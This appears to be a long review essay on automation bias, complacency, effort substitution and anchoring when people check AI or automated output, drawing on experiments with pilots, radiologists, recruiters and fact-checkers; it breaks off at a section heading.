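Wanting to do well may not be enough to keep people alert. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) reviews decades of research in which vigilance declined quickly and attempts to motivate people often failed to prevent it. If so, people sometimes fail to check because their attention is limited, not because they have decided that checking isn't worth the trouble.

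### How much checking is enough?

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. An operator can't watch several instruments at once, so even one who checks them on the best possible schedule will miss some brief signals. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should look at each instrument and find that the operator looked less often. Without such a standard, Moray and Inagaki wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for what may be poor system design.

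Accident investigations are open to the same objection, because investigators know the outcome. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss in which British railway workers walked back along a line that was still open to trains. They had walked it safely earlier that day and assumed they could again. The team agreed afterwards that they had been complacent, but nobody would have investigated the earlier walk.

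In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation changed in reliability caught many more failures than people whose automation had constant reliability, and they did no worse at steering or fuel management. The researchers' instruction to focus on those two tasks therefore doesn't seem to explain why the constant-reliability group missed so many failures, since that group could apparently have caught more without doing much worse at either task. The group also caught fewer failures during the last twenty minutes, when the automation had stopped working altogether and watching the meters was clearly worthwhile. But the experiment recorded what people detected and not where they looked, so it can't show directly that they looked too seldom.

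*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* responds to Moray's challenge by calculating the optimal monitoring pattern for a similar flight simulation. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which is some evidence of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

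The monitoring in Skitka's experiment is harder to defend. A student who obeyed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have responded correctly to 88 events, and students with the aid averaged 88.67. They therefore gained almost nothing from the gauges, which they knew were completely reliable. Students without the aid had to watch the gauges throughout and steered no worse, so it seems that students with the aid could have checked more without steering worse. However, the experiment did not assign values to errors or steering, so nobody can calculate exactly how much checking would have been best.

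### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Even people who are trying to find errors catch a smaller share of them when errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. When a target appears in at most 10% of images, untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

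Targets are often much rarer in real work than in laboratory experiments. In North America, screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Experiments with a high share of cancers may therefore be a poor guide to how well radiologists detect them at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined this problem in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer.

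*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons for the effect. People may end their searches too early, because most searches find nothing. They may also demand stronger evidence before deciding that something is a target. Demanding stronger evidence can be rational, as signal detection theory shows. If p is the share of cases that contain an error, an ideal checker should flag a doubtful case when

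Suppose an automated system makes an error with probability p, and the person using it must decide from the available evidence whether to report one. Reporting an error does less expected harm than staying silent when (probability of this evidence if there is an error ÷ probability of this evidence if there is none) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (harm from a false alarm ÷ harm from a missed error). The more reliable the system is, the smaller p is, and the stronger the evidence must be to justify reporting an error.

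Suppose a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. The ideal checker then flags a case only if the evidence favours an error by more than 1 to 1 when half of all cases contain one, 9 to 1 when 10% do, and 49 to 1 when 2% do. As errors become rarer, the checker therefore lets a larger share of the doubtful ones through. But if a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 2% falls back to 1 to 1. So a radiologist who became more reluctant to flag tumours just because they are rare could be making a serious mistake.

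Some misses come from wandering attention rather than from the threshold people set for reporting a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which a better understanding of the consequences would not prevent.

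The effect is also hard to remove. Researchers in one series of experiments tried seven remedies, including adding a second searcher and making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms.

### When worse checking lets fewer errors through

Suppose a company replaces an AI tool that gets 10% of its outputs wrong with one that gets 2% wrong, and its staff go from catching 80% of the errors to catching 40%.

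| Per 1,000 outputs | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 20 (2.0%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The staff are now half as good at catching errors, yet fewer errors get through. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 20 would get through, the same number as before. An experiment that measured only the detection rate would show a sharp decline, even though fewer errors were reaching the company's customers.

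Still, if the staff had kept catching 80% of errors, only 4 would have got through, so the decline in checking lets through 8 more. If each takes an hour to repair, that adds 480 minutes of work per 1,000 outputs, or about 29 seconds per output. Staff are right to check less if keeping up the old detection rate would take them more than 29 extra seconds per output, but they are complacent if it would take only ten.

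This calculation assumes that the new tool's errors are no worse than the old one's. But the remaining mistakes could be subtler and more damaging. If they were 1.7 times as harmful on average, 12 of them would do slightly more harm than the earlier 20.

### Do professionals do better?

The clearest experimental estimate for professionals comes from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

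| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts. However, the table compares ratings made after right and wrong suggestions, with no baseline of ratings made without a suggestion. Part of each gap may therefore come from correct suggestions that helped, and the figures don't show how often radiologists abandoned a rating they would otherwise have got right.

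The radiologists' trust may also have been reasonable at first. Someone who knew nothing about the system and judged its first ten suggestions to be right could reasonably have expected it to be right about 92% of the time (11 ÷ 12, by a standard rule for estimating a probability from a run of successes). Its accuracy then fell to 70% without warning. That can excuse some of the misplaced trust, but the radiologists also had the image to judge by.

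*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers gave 63% both times. Each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition, so the results may depend heavily on a few individuals.

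Wrong advice has also misled clinicians outside these two areas. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. It also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers into errors on hard cases. As in Skitka's experiment, a tool can improve overall performance and still cause mistakes that people would not have made alone.

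Researchers have begun to run similar tests with language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents a numerical estimate of cancer risk with a written interpretation, and made some of this advice wrong. It counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That rule can overstate the AI's influence, because some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI.

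### From gauges to arguments

Checking AI text often takes much longer than checking cockpit automation, so it can be sensible to check it less. A pilot can check an alarm by glancing at a gauge, but a person who receives a legal memo from a chatbot may need an hour to look up the cases it cites. Skitka's finding that people ignored a quick and perfect check therefore doesn't show that chatbot users check too little.

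Omission errors carry over more directly. A summary that leaves out an important exception gives the reader no more warning than an alarm that fails to sound. To find the gap, the reader would have to go back to the original document, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Reading is also more like visual search than like the classic vigilance experiments, in which signals appear briefly and vanish. A paragraph stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so readers, like radiologists, decide when they have looked long enough. But people in a search experiment know what the target looks like, whereas an error in an argument might be a false date, an invented source or a step that doesn't follow. That variety probably makes errors harder to find, though a contradiction in the text can help readers notice one.

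Unlike an alarm, a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language strengthens automation bias, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly. These reasons could lead even people who check carefully to discount contrary evidence they have already seen.

Chatbot users also get less feedback than the participants in the 1992 experiment, who saw a pointer return to the centre when they caught a fault. Suppose a tool gets one answer in ten wrong, and a user checks three answers in ten and assumes the rest are correct. She will find errors in 3% of all answers. In the earlier example, where a two-minute check can save an hour of repairs, checking saves time only if more than one answer in thirty is wrong. If she takes 3% as the error rate, she will conclude that she can stop checking, and after that she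 will find even fewer errors that could change her mind.

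## Do people work less hard when the AI is better?

In the cockpit experiments, people missed failures largely because their attention was elsewhere. With effort substitution, people may instead decide the effort isn't worthwhile, because a good tool leaves them less to add. If they cut back enough, they might make worse decisions with a good tool than with a poor one.

### How a better machine can lead to worse decisions

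*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) gives a simple model of this. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad, and a machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates follow the density a·s^(a−1), and those of bad candidates follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the machine's precision. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

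After seeing the score, the recruiter can act on it or study the application, which always reveals whether the candidate is good. A correct decision earns 1 point, and the effort of studying takes away C points. The recruiter uses Bayes' theorem to work out the probability that the candidate is good given the score (the posterior), and studies the application only if the posterior lies between C and 1−C. Outside that range, acting on the score is already right with a probability above 1−C, so studying would raise the chance of a correct decision by less than C.

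Suppose half of all candidates are good. The posterior is then s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)], and it equals C at the score

s* = r ÷ (1 + r), where r = (C ÷ (1 − C))^(1/(a−1)).

The recruiter rejects everyone who scores below s*, accepts everyone above 1−s*, and studies the rest. Mistakes occur only when a good candidate scores below s* or a bad one scores above 1−s*. Either kind of candidate is misjudged with probability s*^a, so the recruiter and machine together are right with probability 1 − s*^a. A machine deciding alone would use a cutoff of 0.5 and be right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a. The results for C = 0.4 are as follows.

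| Precision a | Accuracy of machine alone | Applications studied | Joint accuracy | Recruiter's payoff (accuracy minus cost of effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 56% | 79% | 92% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 41% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 88% | 8% | 91% | 0.88 |

When the machine improves from 56% to 65%, joint accuracy drops by nine points. This recruiter knows exactly how good the machine is and always makes the best choice, and her payoff rises in every row. Joint decisions can therefore get worse in this model without any misjudgement.

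A false belief about the machine's precision can even improve decisions. Suppose the precision is 1.5 but the recruiter thinks it is 1.2. She then studies 79% of applications instead of 41%, and joint accuracy rises from 83% to 96%. Her own payoff falls from 0.67 to 0.64, because much of the extra studying takes more effort than the added accuracy is worth to her.

The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that studying always reveals the truth. Under that assumption, an unaided recruiter is always right, so an imperfect machine can only lower accuracy. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort only improved the odds of being right, accuracy would follow a J shape instead of a U as the machine got better. The recruiters in his experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own, so following a machine that is right 85% of the time may be their most accurate choice as well as their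 easiest.

### Who pays for the saved effort?

An employer usually cares more about mistakes than the employee does, and less about how tiring the work is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference. In its default example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12.

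Suppose that doing a task by hand takes a worker 2 units of effort, and that she is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. Working by hand gives her 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5 units. Handing the task to the AI unchecked gives her 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so she hands it over. The employer's payoff, which subtracts 30% of her effort, falls from 6.9 units to 4.9. In this model a worker does best by handing over either every task or none, so a slight improvement in the AI can make her switch from doing every task by hand to handing them all over.

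Other people can lose out too. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton report a field experiment on an online labour market. Employers who were offered AI-written first drafts of job adverts spent 44% less time writing them and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires did not rise. The adverts were more generic, and many of the extra ones came from employers who were less serious about hiring. Jobseekers wasted some time on applications that did not lead to a hire.

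*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a sign that separates sensible cutbacks in checking AI drafts from misplaced trust. When the cutback is sensible, the share of drafts that go out with an error does not rise. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through loses 600 minutes. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(q ÷ 0.0085) minutes per draft, which is about 12 minutes when q is 10% and 4 when it is 2%. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the worker with the better AI checks far less and lets through no more mistakes.

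Suppose the worker thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%. She checks each draft for less than a minute, which saves about 12 minutes, but once someone has dealt with the extra errors, the net loss is about 33 minutes per draft. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, she loses only about seven minutes per draft.

In Lijo's basic model, a better AI lets more errors through only if the worker has a false belief. In Dell'Acqua's model, errors can rise even without a false belief, because the worker either studies fully or not at all. So a rise in errors after an upgrade suggests, but doesn't prove, that workers trusted the AI too much. Lijo tested his predictions only on AI reviewers, so his tests don't show whether people check this way.

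### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, paid about $40 an hour on average, to screen candidates for a software job that required strong maths. Each recruiter judged 44 applications and decided whom to interview. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he could compare every decision with the applicant's measured ability. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of an application, and the website recorded their clicks and time. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

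He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a near-perfect one. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters practised on four applications without AI and eight with it, and were told after each one whether they were right. The main analysis covers the other 32 applications, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages without AI.

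| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | none given | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. The 85% AI raised it by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The one-point gap between them could easily be chance, because a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time if the two tools were equally helpful (p = 0.52).

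Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions rests mainly on another measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher on this scale, with p between 0.05 and 0.06. But confidence alone can raise the score. A group that gets 75% of its decisions right would gain half a point by being one step more confident about every decision. Recruiters who spent longer on each application may simply have felt more confident.

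The rate of following the weaker AI is also puzzling. If an unaided recruiter (72% accurate) and the weaker AI (75% accurate) made their errors independently, they would agree on about 61% of candidates. Recruiters who were shown this AI's advice agreed with it only 53% of the time. Either they deliberately contradicted some of its advice, or the measure counts something narrower than agreement. Dell'Acqua does not comment on this.

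### A weak tool raised effort

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less per application than those without AI, a difference well within chance. Those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds more, an increase of about 50%. If good AI made people lazy, the first difference should have been much larger, so the results fit a weak tool raising effort better than a good tool lowering it.

That is a problem for the model as well as for the title. In the model's equal-odds case, an unaided recruiter already studies every application, so no machine can make her work harder. The model also predicts that a near-perfect machine removes all effort. But recruiters who had read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still clicked as often as recruiters without one. They also overruled it in 15% of cases, which lowered their accuracy by about 15 points.

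The pay may explain part of this. Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters for an hour, and 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes, so they had time to spare. Recruiters with the weaker AI opened about as many sections of each application as everyone else, so they probably spent the extra ten seconds thinking about what they had already seen. People have a reason to compare an adviser's view with their own when the adviser is often wrong.

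*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* reports a similar pattern with a different kind of tool. In this 2026 experiment, people answered questions about videos, and some of the participants had an AI assistant that gave deceptive answers. With short videos, the deceptive assistant made people 1.5% slower than those who had only the video. With long videos, it still saved them 24% of their time, though a helpful assistant saved more. Some participants may have grown suspicious and checked its answers.

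Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker AI's benefit came mainly from experienced recruiters. Their accuracy rose by 3.1 points with it, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups benefited differently. His abstract also says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. Their accuracy rose by about 2.7 points between the first and second half of the main task, but recruiters without any AI improved by 2.9.

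Later accounts make the findings sound stronger. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that also appeared on Big Think, describes recruiters with the better AI as lazy and careless. It also says they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, when they did slightly better. The MIT economists whose experiment comes next cite the study as showing that more precise AI cut effort by nearly 40%. That matches the difference in time spent between the 75% and 85% groups. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, the drop was 7% and not statistically significant.

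### The better AI alone beat the recruiters who used it

The economist Jason Collins objects to the lesson people usually draw from the experiment. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he points out that recruiters using an AI that was 85% accurate by itself were right about 74% of the time, so they lost about ten points by overruling it. On this reading, the recruiters relied on the AI too little, and a firm that wants accurate screening should take them off the task. Other studies also find that people with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

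The recruiters' main error was underreliance. A recruiter who had accepted every recommendation without opening an application would have beaten nearly everyone in her group. Dell'Acqua might reply that firms have other reasons to keep people alert. He mentions websites that help applicants tailor their CVs to screening software, and an attentive recruiter might notice such a CV when the software doesn't. But none of the applications in the experiment had been tailored in this way, so the experiment can't show whether alert recruiters would have caught one.

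Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. The instructions said the 85% AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that people reacted to these words and not to the numbers. One test would be to give the better AI the weaker one's description. If recruiters then worked harder with it, the firm could keep the better AI and change its description.

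Recruiters could hardly have learned how good their AI was from practice. Over eight applications, the 75% AI would get six right on average and the 85% AI would get 6.8, a difference too small to notice. Most of what recruiters knew about their AI's quality must have come from the description.

Collins expects that the accuracy difference would not replicate but is more hopeful about the time difference. There seems to be no direct replication or journal version of the study so far. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua did postdoctoral work, still presents the study as part of its foundational research.

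### Fact-checking with a confident AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o beside each statement and knew that the researchers had calibrated it against the true answers. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a better chance in a $20 lottery.

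People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. That comparison alone can't show that the AI's confidence reduced effort, because statements that are easy for the AI may also be easy for people. To address this, a second experiment gave each person 40 statements and showed the AI's assessment for only some of them.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Effect of showing it on time | Effect on use of outside sources |
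|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |

Here a confident AI did reduce effort. People spent an average of 44.6 seconds on a statement when they saw the AI's assessment and 48.3 seconds when they didn't. Yet their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the AI's information helped accuracy more than the research it replaced would have.

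Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much doing less research reduced the accuracy people would have reached from their own information alone. Across all statements, that accuracy fell by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It fell by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Where the AI rated a statement above 75%, people saved seven seconds and lost almost no accuracy, which seems a sensible trade.

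The experiment also tests the central claim of Dell'Acqua's model. Suppose one AI rates two statements at 50% each, and a better one rates them at 20% and 80%. If people's effort fell steeply enough as the AI's confidence rose, they would judge the statements more accurately with the first AI. Agarwal and colleagues instead found that more precise information improved accuracy, even though people worked less when they had it. By their estimates, people were right about 62% of the time when the AI's rating was 50%, 73% when it was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%.

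If anything, participants relied too little on the AI when it was confident. Whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have scored better by following it. The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence in what people had found out themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting distrust of the AI.

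GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, Sol alone matched the answer key on 86.4% of statements. They predict that people who see Sol's assessments would be right on 83.0% of statements, compared with 74.1% with GPT-4o's assessments. This assumes that people would respond the same way to an assessment of 95% from either model. Someone who has used a very reliable model for months might stop looking things up altogether, and a one-hour experiment can't rule that out.

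### Faster work of the same quality

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of thirteen language models of varying quality. Their tasks included revising a financial report and evaluating a vendor's contract. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Having any AI raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9.

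Each year of progress in AI models cut the time people took to complete tasks by about 8%. The quality of the models' own output rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of the work people handed in with the models' help stayed flat. Merali concludes that users aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it.

The pay scheme encouraged this to some extent. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable task and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so a 7 paid no better than a 5. But the average grade with AI was below 4, and many people could still have earned more by doing better work. They may have thought their work was good enough, or decided that a higher grade wasn't worth the time. Only the first would be a misjudgement, and distinguishing the two would require measuring what grade people expected.

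People who spend less time on a task with a better model aren't necessarily being less careful, since its output may need fewer corrections. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the legal requirements for ruling against someone who had not answered a lawsuit. With an AI tool, they worked more than 25% faster and were 5.3 points more accurate. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made people worse at inspecting software requirements without significantly changing how long they took.

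People can feel they are working less hard even when the time taken barely changes. Across 24 simple tasks, Yu and colleagues found that AI lowered people's average rating of mental effort from 2.35 to 1.76, with a significant drop on 17 of the tasks. Other participants accurately predicted the effort of working with AI but overestimated the effort of working alone. This misjudgement matters for effort substitution because people who expect a task to be harder than it is have too much reason to hand it over.

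### When a better tool brings out more effort

People don't always work less hard when the AI is better. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing instructions for an image generator. The researchers gave some people DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which model they had. Everyone had at least ten attempts.

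People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what the better model could do. When GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts, the improvement was 58% smaller.

Jahani and colleagues' model shows how a better image generator can lead people to put in either more effort or less. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the generator's capacity, s the user's skill and x the user's effort, and each unit of effort reduces the user's net benefit by k. The best amount of effort is then ln(θs ÷ k) ÷ θs. Jahani and colleagues say this rises with the generator's capacity, but it rises only until θs is about 2.7 times k, then falls. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best effort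 is 3.5 units at a capacity of 0.2, 3.7 at 0.27, and 2.6 at 0.8. Improving a poor generator makes careful instructions more worthwhile, but once the generator is very good, a rough instruction is nearly enough.

The rewards differed from Merali's too. The bonus went to the top 20% of participants, with no fixed grade at which to stop, so they always had a reason to keep improving. Participants also saw each picture next to the target, so unlike someone editing a consulting report, they could tell at once whether a new instruction had helped.

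### Doing less because the work feels less meaningful

In all these models, people do less because they expect the AI to do the job well. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes a 2026 experiment that points to another reason. Researchers showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. They told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI had. Participants could then volunteer a slogan of their own.

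About 26% of participants offered one, and the AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points. As in other studies of AI labels, people who saw the label thought less of the same slogans. If they had been weighing effort against the quality of the AI's work, as Dell'Acqua's recruiter does, this lower opinion should have made them more willing to help. They also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, which may be why fewer of them offered one.

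## Does reading an AI draft first pull a person's own answer towards it?

People who add something of their own to an AI draft often read the draft first. Their version may then end up closer to the AI's than if they had started from a blank page. This is anchoring if the draft influences them more than its value as evidence justifies.

### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the best-known demonstration of a starting number pulling people's estimates towards it. They spun a wheel to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. The 55-point gap between the starting numbers produced a 20-point gap between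 the estimates, about 36% as large, although everyone had watched the wheel produce the number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group shown 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, but only 512 in the group shown the same numbers in ascending order. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Both medians were far below the right answer, 40,320.

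Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too early. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people tend to stop at the first value that seems plausible, at least when they came up with the anchor themselves. The other main explanation is selective recall. To decide whether the figure is above or below 65%, people consider whether it could be 65%, which makes them think of reasons why it might be high, such as how many African countries they can name. Those reasons are still on their minds when they make their own estimates.

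An AI draft could pull a person's answer towards it in two ways. An editor may stop making changes as soon as the text is acceptable, which is a kind of insufficient adjustment. Or a reader who asks whether the draft's recommendation could be right may think mostly of points in its favour. More effort should help the editor, but it might not help the reader, who could spend it finding more support for the draft.

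### What a draft fixes besides the answer

A draft sets the order of the points, the options under discussion and what is left out, whereas a number can only pull an estimate up or down. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a memo on cutting travel costs, and the draft compares cheaper hotels with an annual cap on flights. She may correct the figures and reverse the recommendation without asking whether the meetings could take place online. Researchers who measured only how far she moved from the draft's recommendation would conclude that she had been quite independent.

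An AI draft can also widen the options a person considers. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases to doctors and to PULSE, a medical AI system that searches the research literature. PULSE and each doctor gave four possible diagnoses per case. Across the cases, PULSE named 270 different diseases, while junior specialists named an average of 198. A doctor who reads such a list first may consider a disease they would not otherwise have thought of.

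### How far should a person move?

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 40, sees an AI estimate of 70 and settles on 58 has moved 18 of the 30 points, a weight of 0.6. Whether that is too much influence depends on how accurate the person and the AI are.

Suppose the person's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the final estimate gives the AI a weight of w, its average squared error is

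w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 20².

The typical error is smallest when the weight on the AI's estimate is w = 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. The best final estimate is then 64, with a typical error of about 8.9. The person who stopped at 58 moved too little. Their weight of 0.6 gives a typical error of 10, no better than copying the AI's estimate.

The best weight depends on the assumptions. If the AI's typical error were 40, the best weight would be only 0.2, and a person who moved to 58 would have gone much too far. If the AI's typical error were 10 but its mistakes tended to go the same way as the person's (a correlation of 0.5), the best weight would be 1, because the person's own guess would add nothing. People may not take this correlation into account. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information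 and gave those predictions too little weight.

AI advice usually contains some information, so moving towards it doesn't prove anchoring. With the wheel of fortune, by contrast, any movement towards the number was an error because the number was uninformative.

### Before or after the AI?

Researchers can also look for anchoring by giving people the same case and the same AI advice in different orders. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion either way, so if people's conclusions differ, at least one order must be distorting their judgement. It could be either order, because people who answer before seeing the advice may anchor on their own answer.

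In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their diagnosis. The assessment gave the AI's confidence that each finding was present, and a red triangle marked findings at 60% or above.

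| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Reported when AI confidence was 60–65% (flagged) | 48% | 40% |
| Reported when AI confidence was 55–59% (not flagged) | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
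| Images on which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows around the 60% mark are the best evidence of anchoring. The AI was almost equally confident about both sets of findings but flagged only one set with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported the flagged set 28 percentage points more often than the unflagged set. For those who made their own diagnosis before seeing it, the difference was 15 points. That group changed its diagnosis in only 5% of the cases where it disagreed with the AI, so most of its 15 points must come from real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the other group suggest that the flag itself influenced the radiologists.

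It is unclear whether seeing the AI at once made the radiologists less accurate. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw it at once and 90% for those who diagnosed first, but this comparison isn't very informative because only 7% of the findings were present, so reporting nothing at all would have been 93% accurate. The rows that separate right from wrong advice are more useful, and they show that people who saw the AI at once followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. But the AI was more accurate than either group, at 94%, so the radiologists who diagnosed first and then hardly changed their answers were probably relying on it too little.

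The pull was also weaker for findings that need urgent care, where mistakes matter more. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged urgent findings when they saw the AI at once and 65% when they diagnosed first. For the other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. This is roughly what one would expect if people saved their independent thinking for serious cases, although Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image, so diagnosing first did not take longer.

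### Newer trials with doctors

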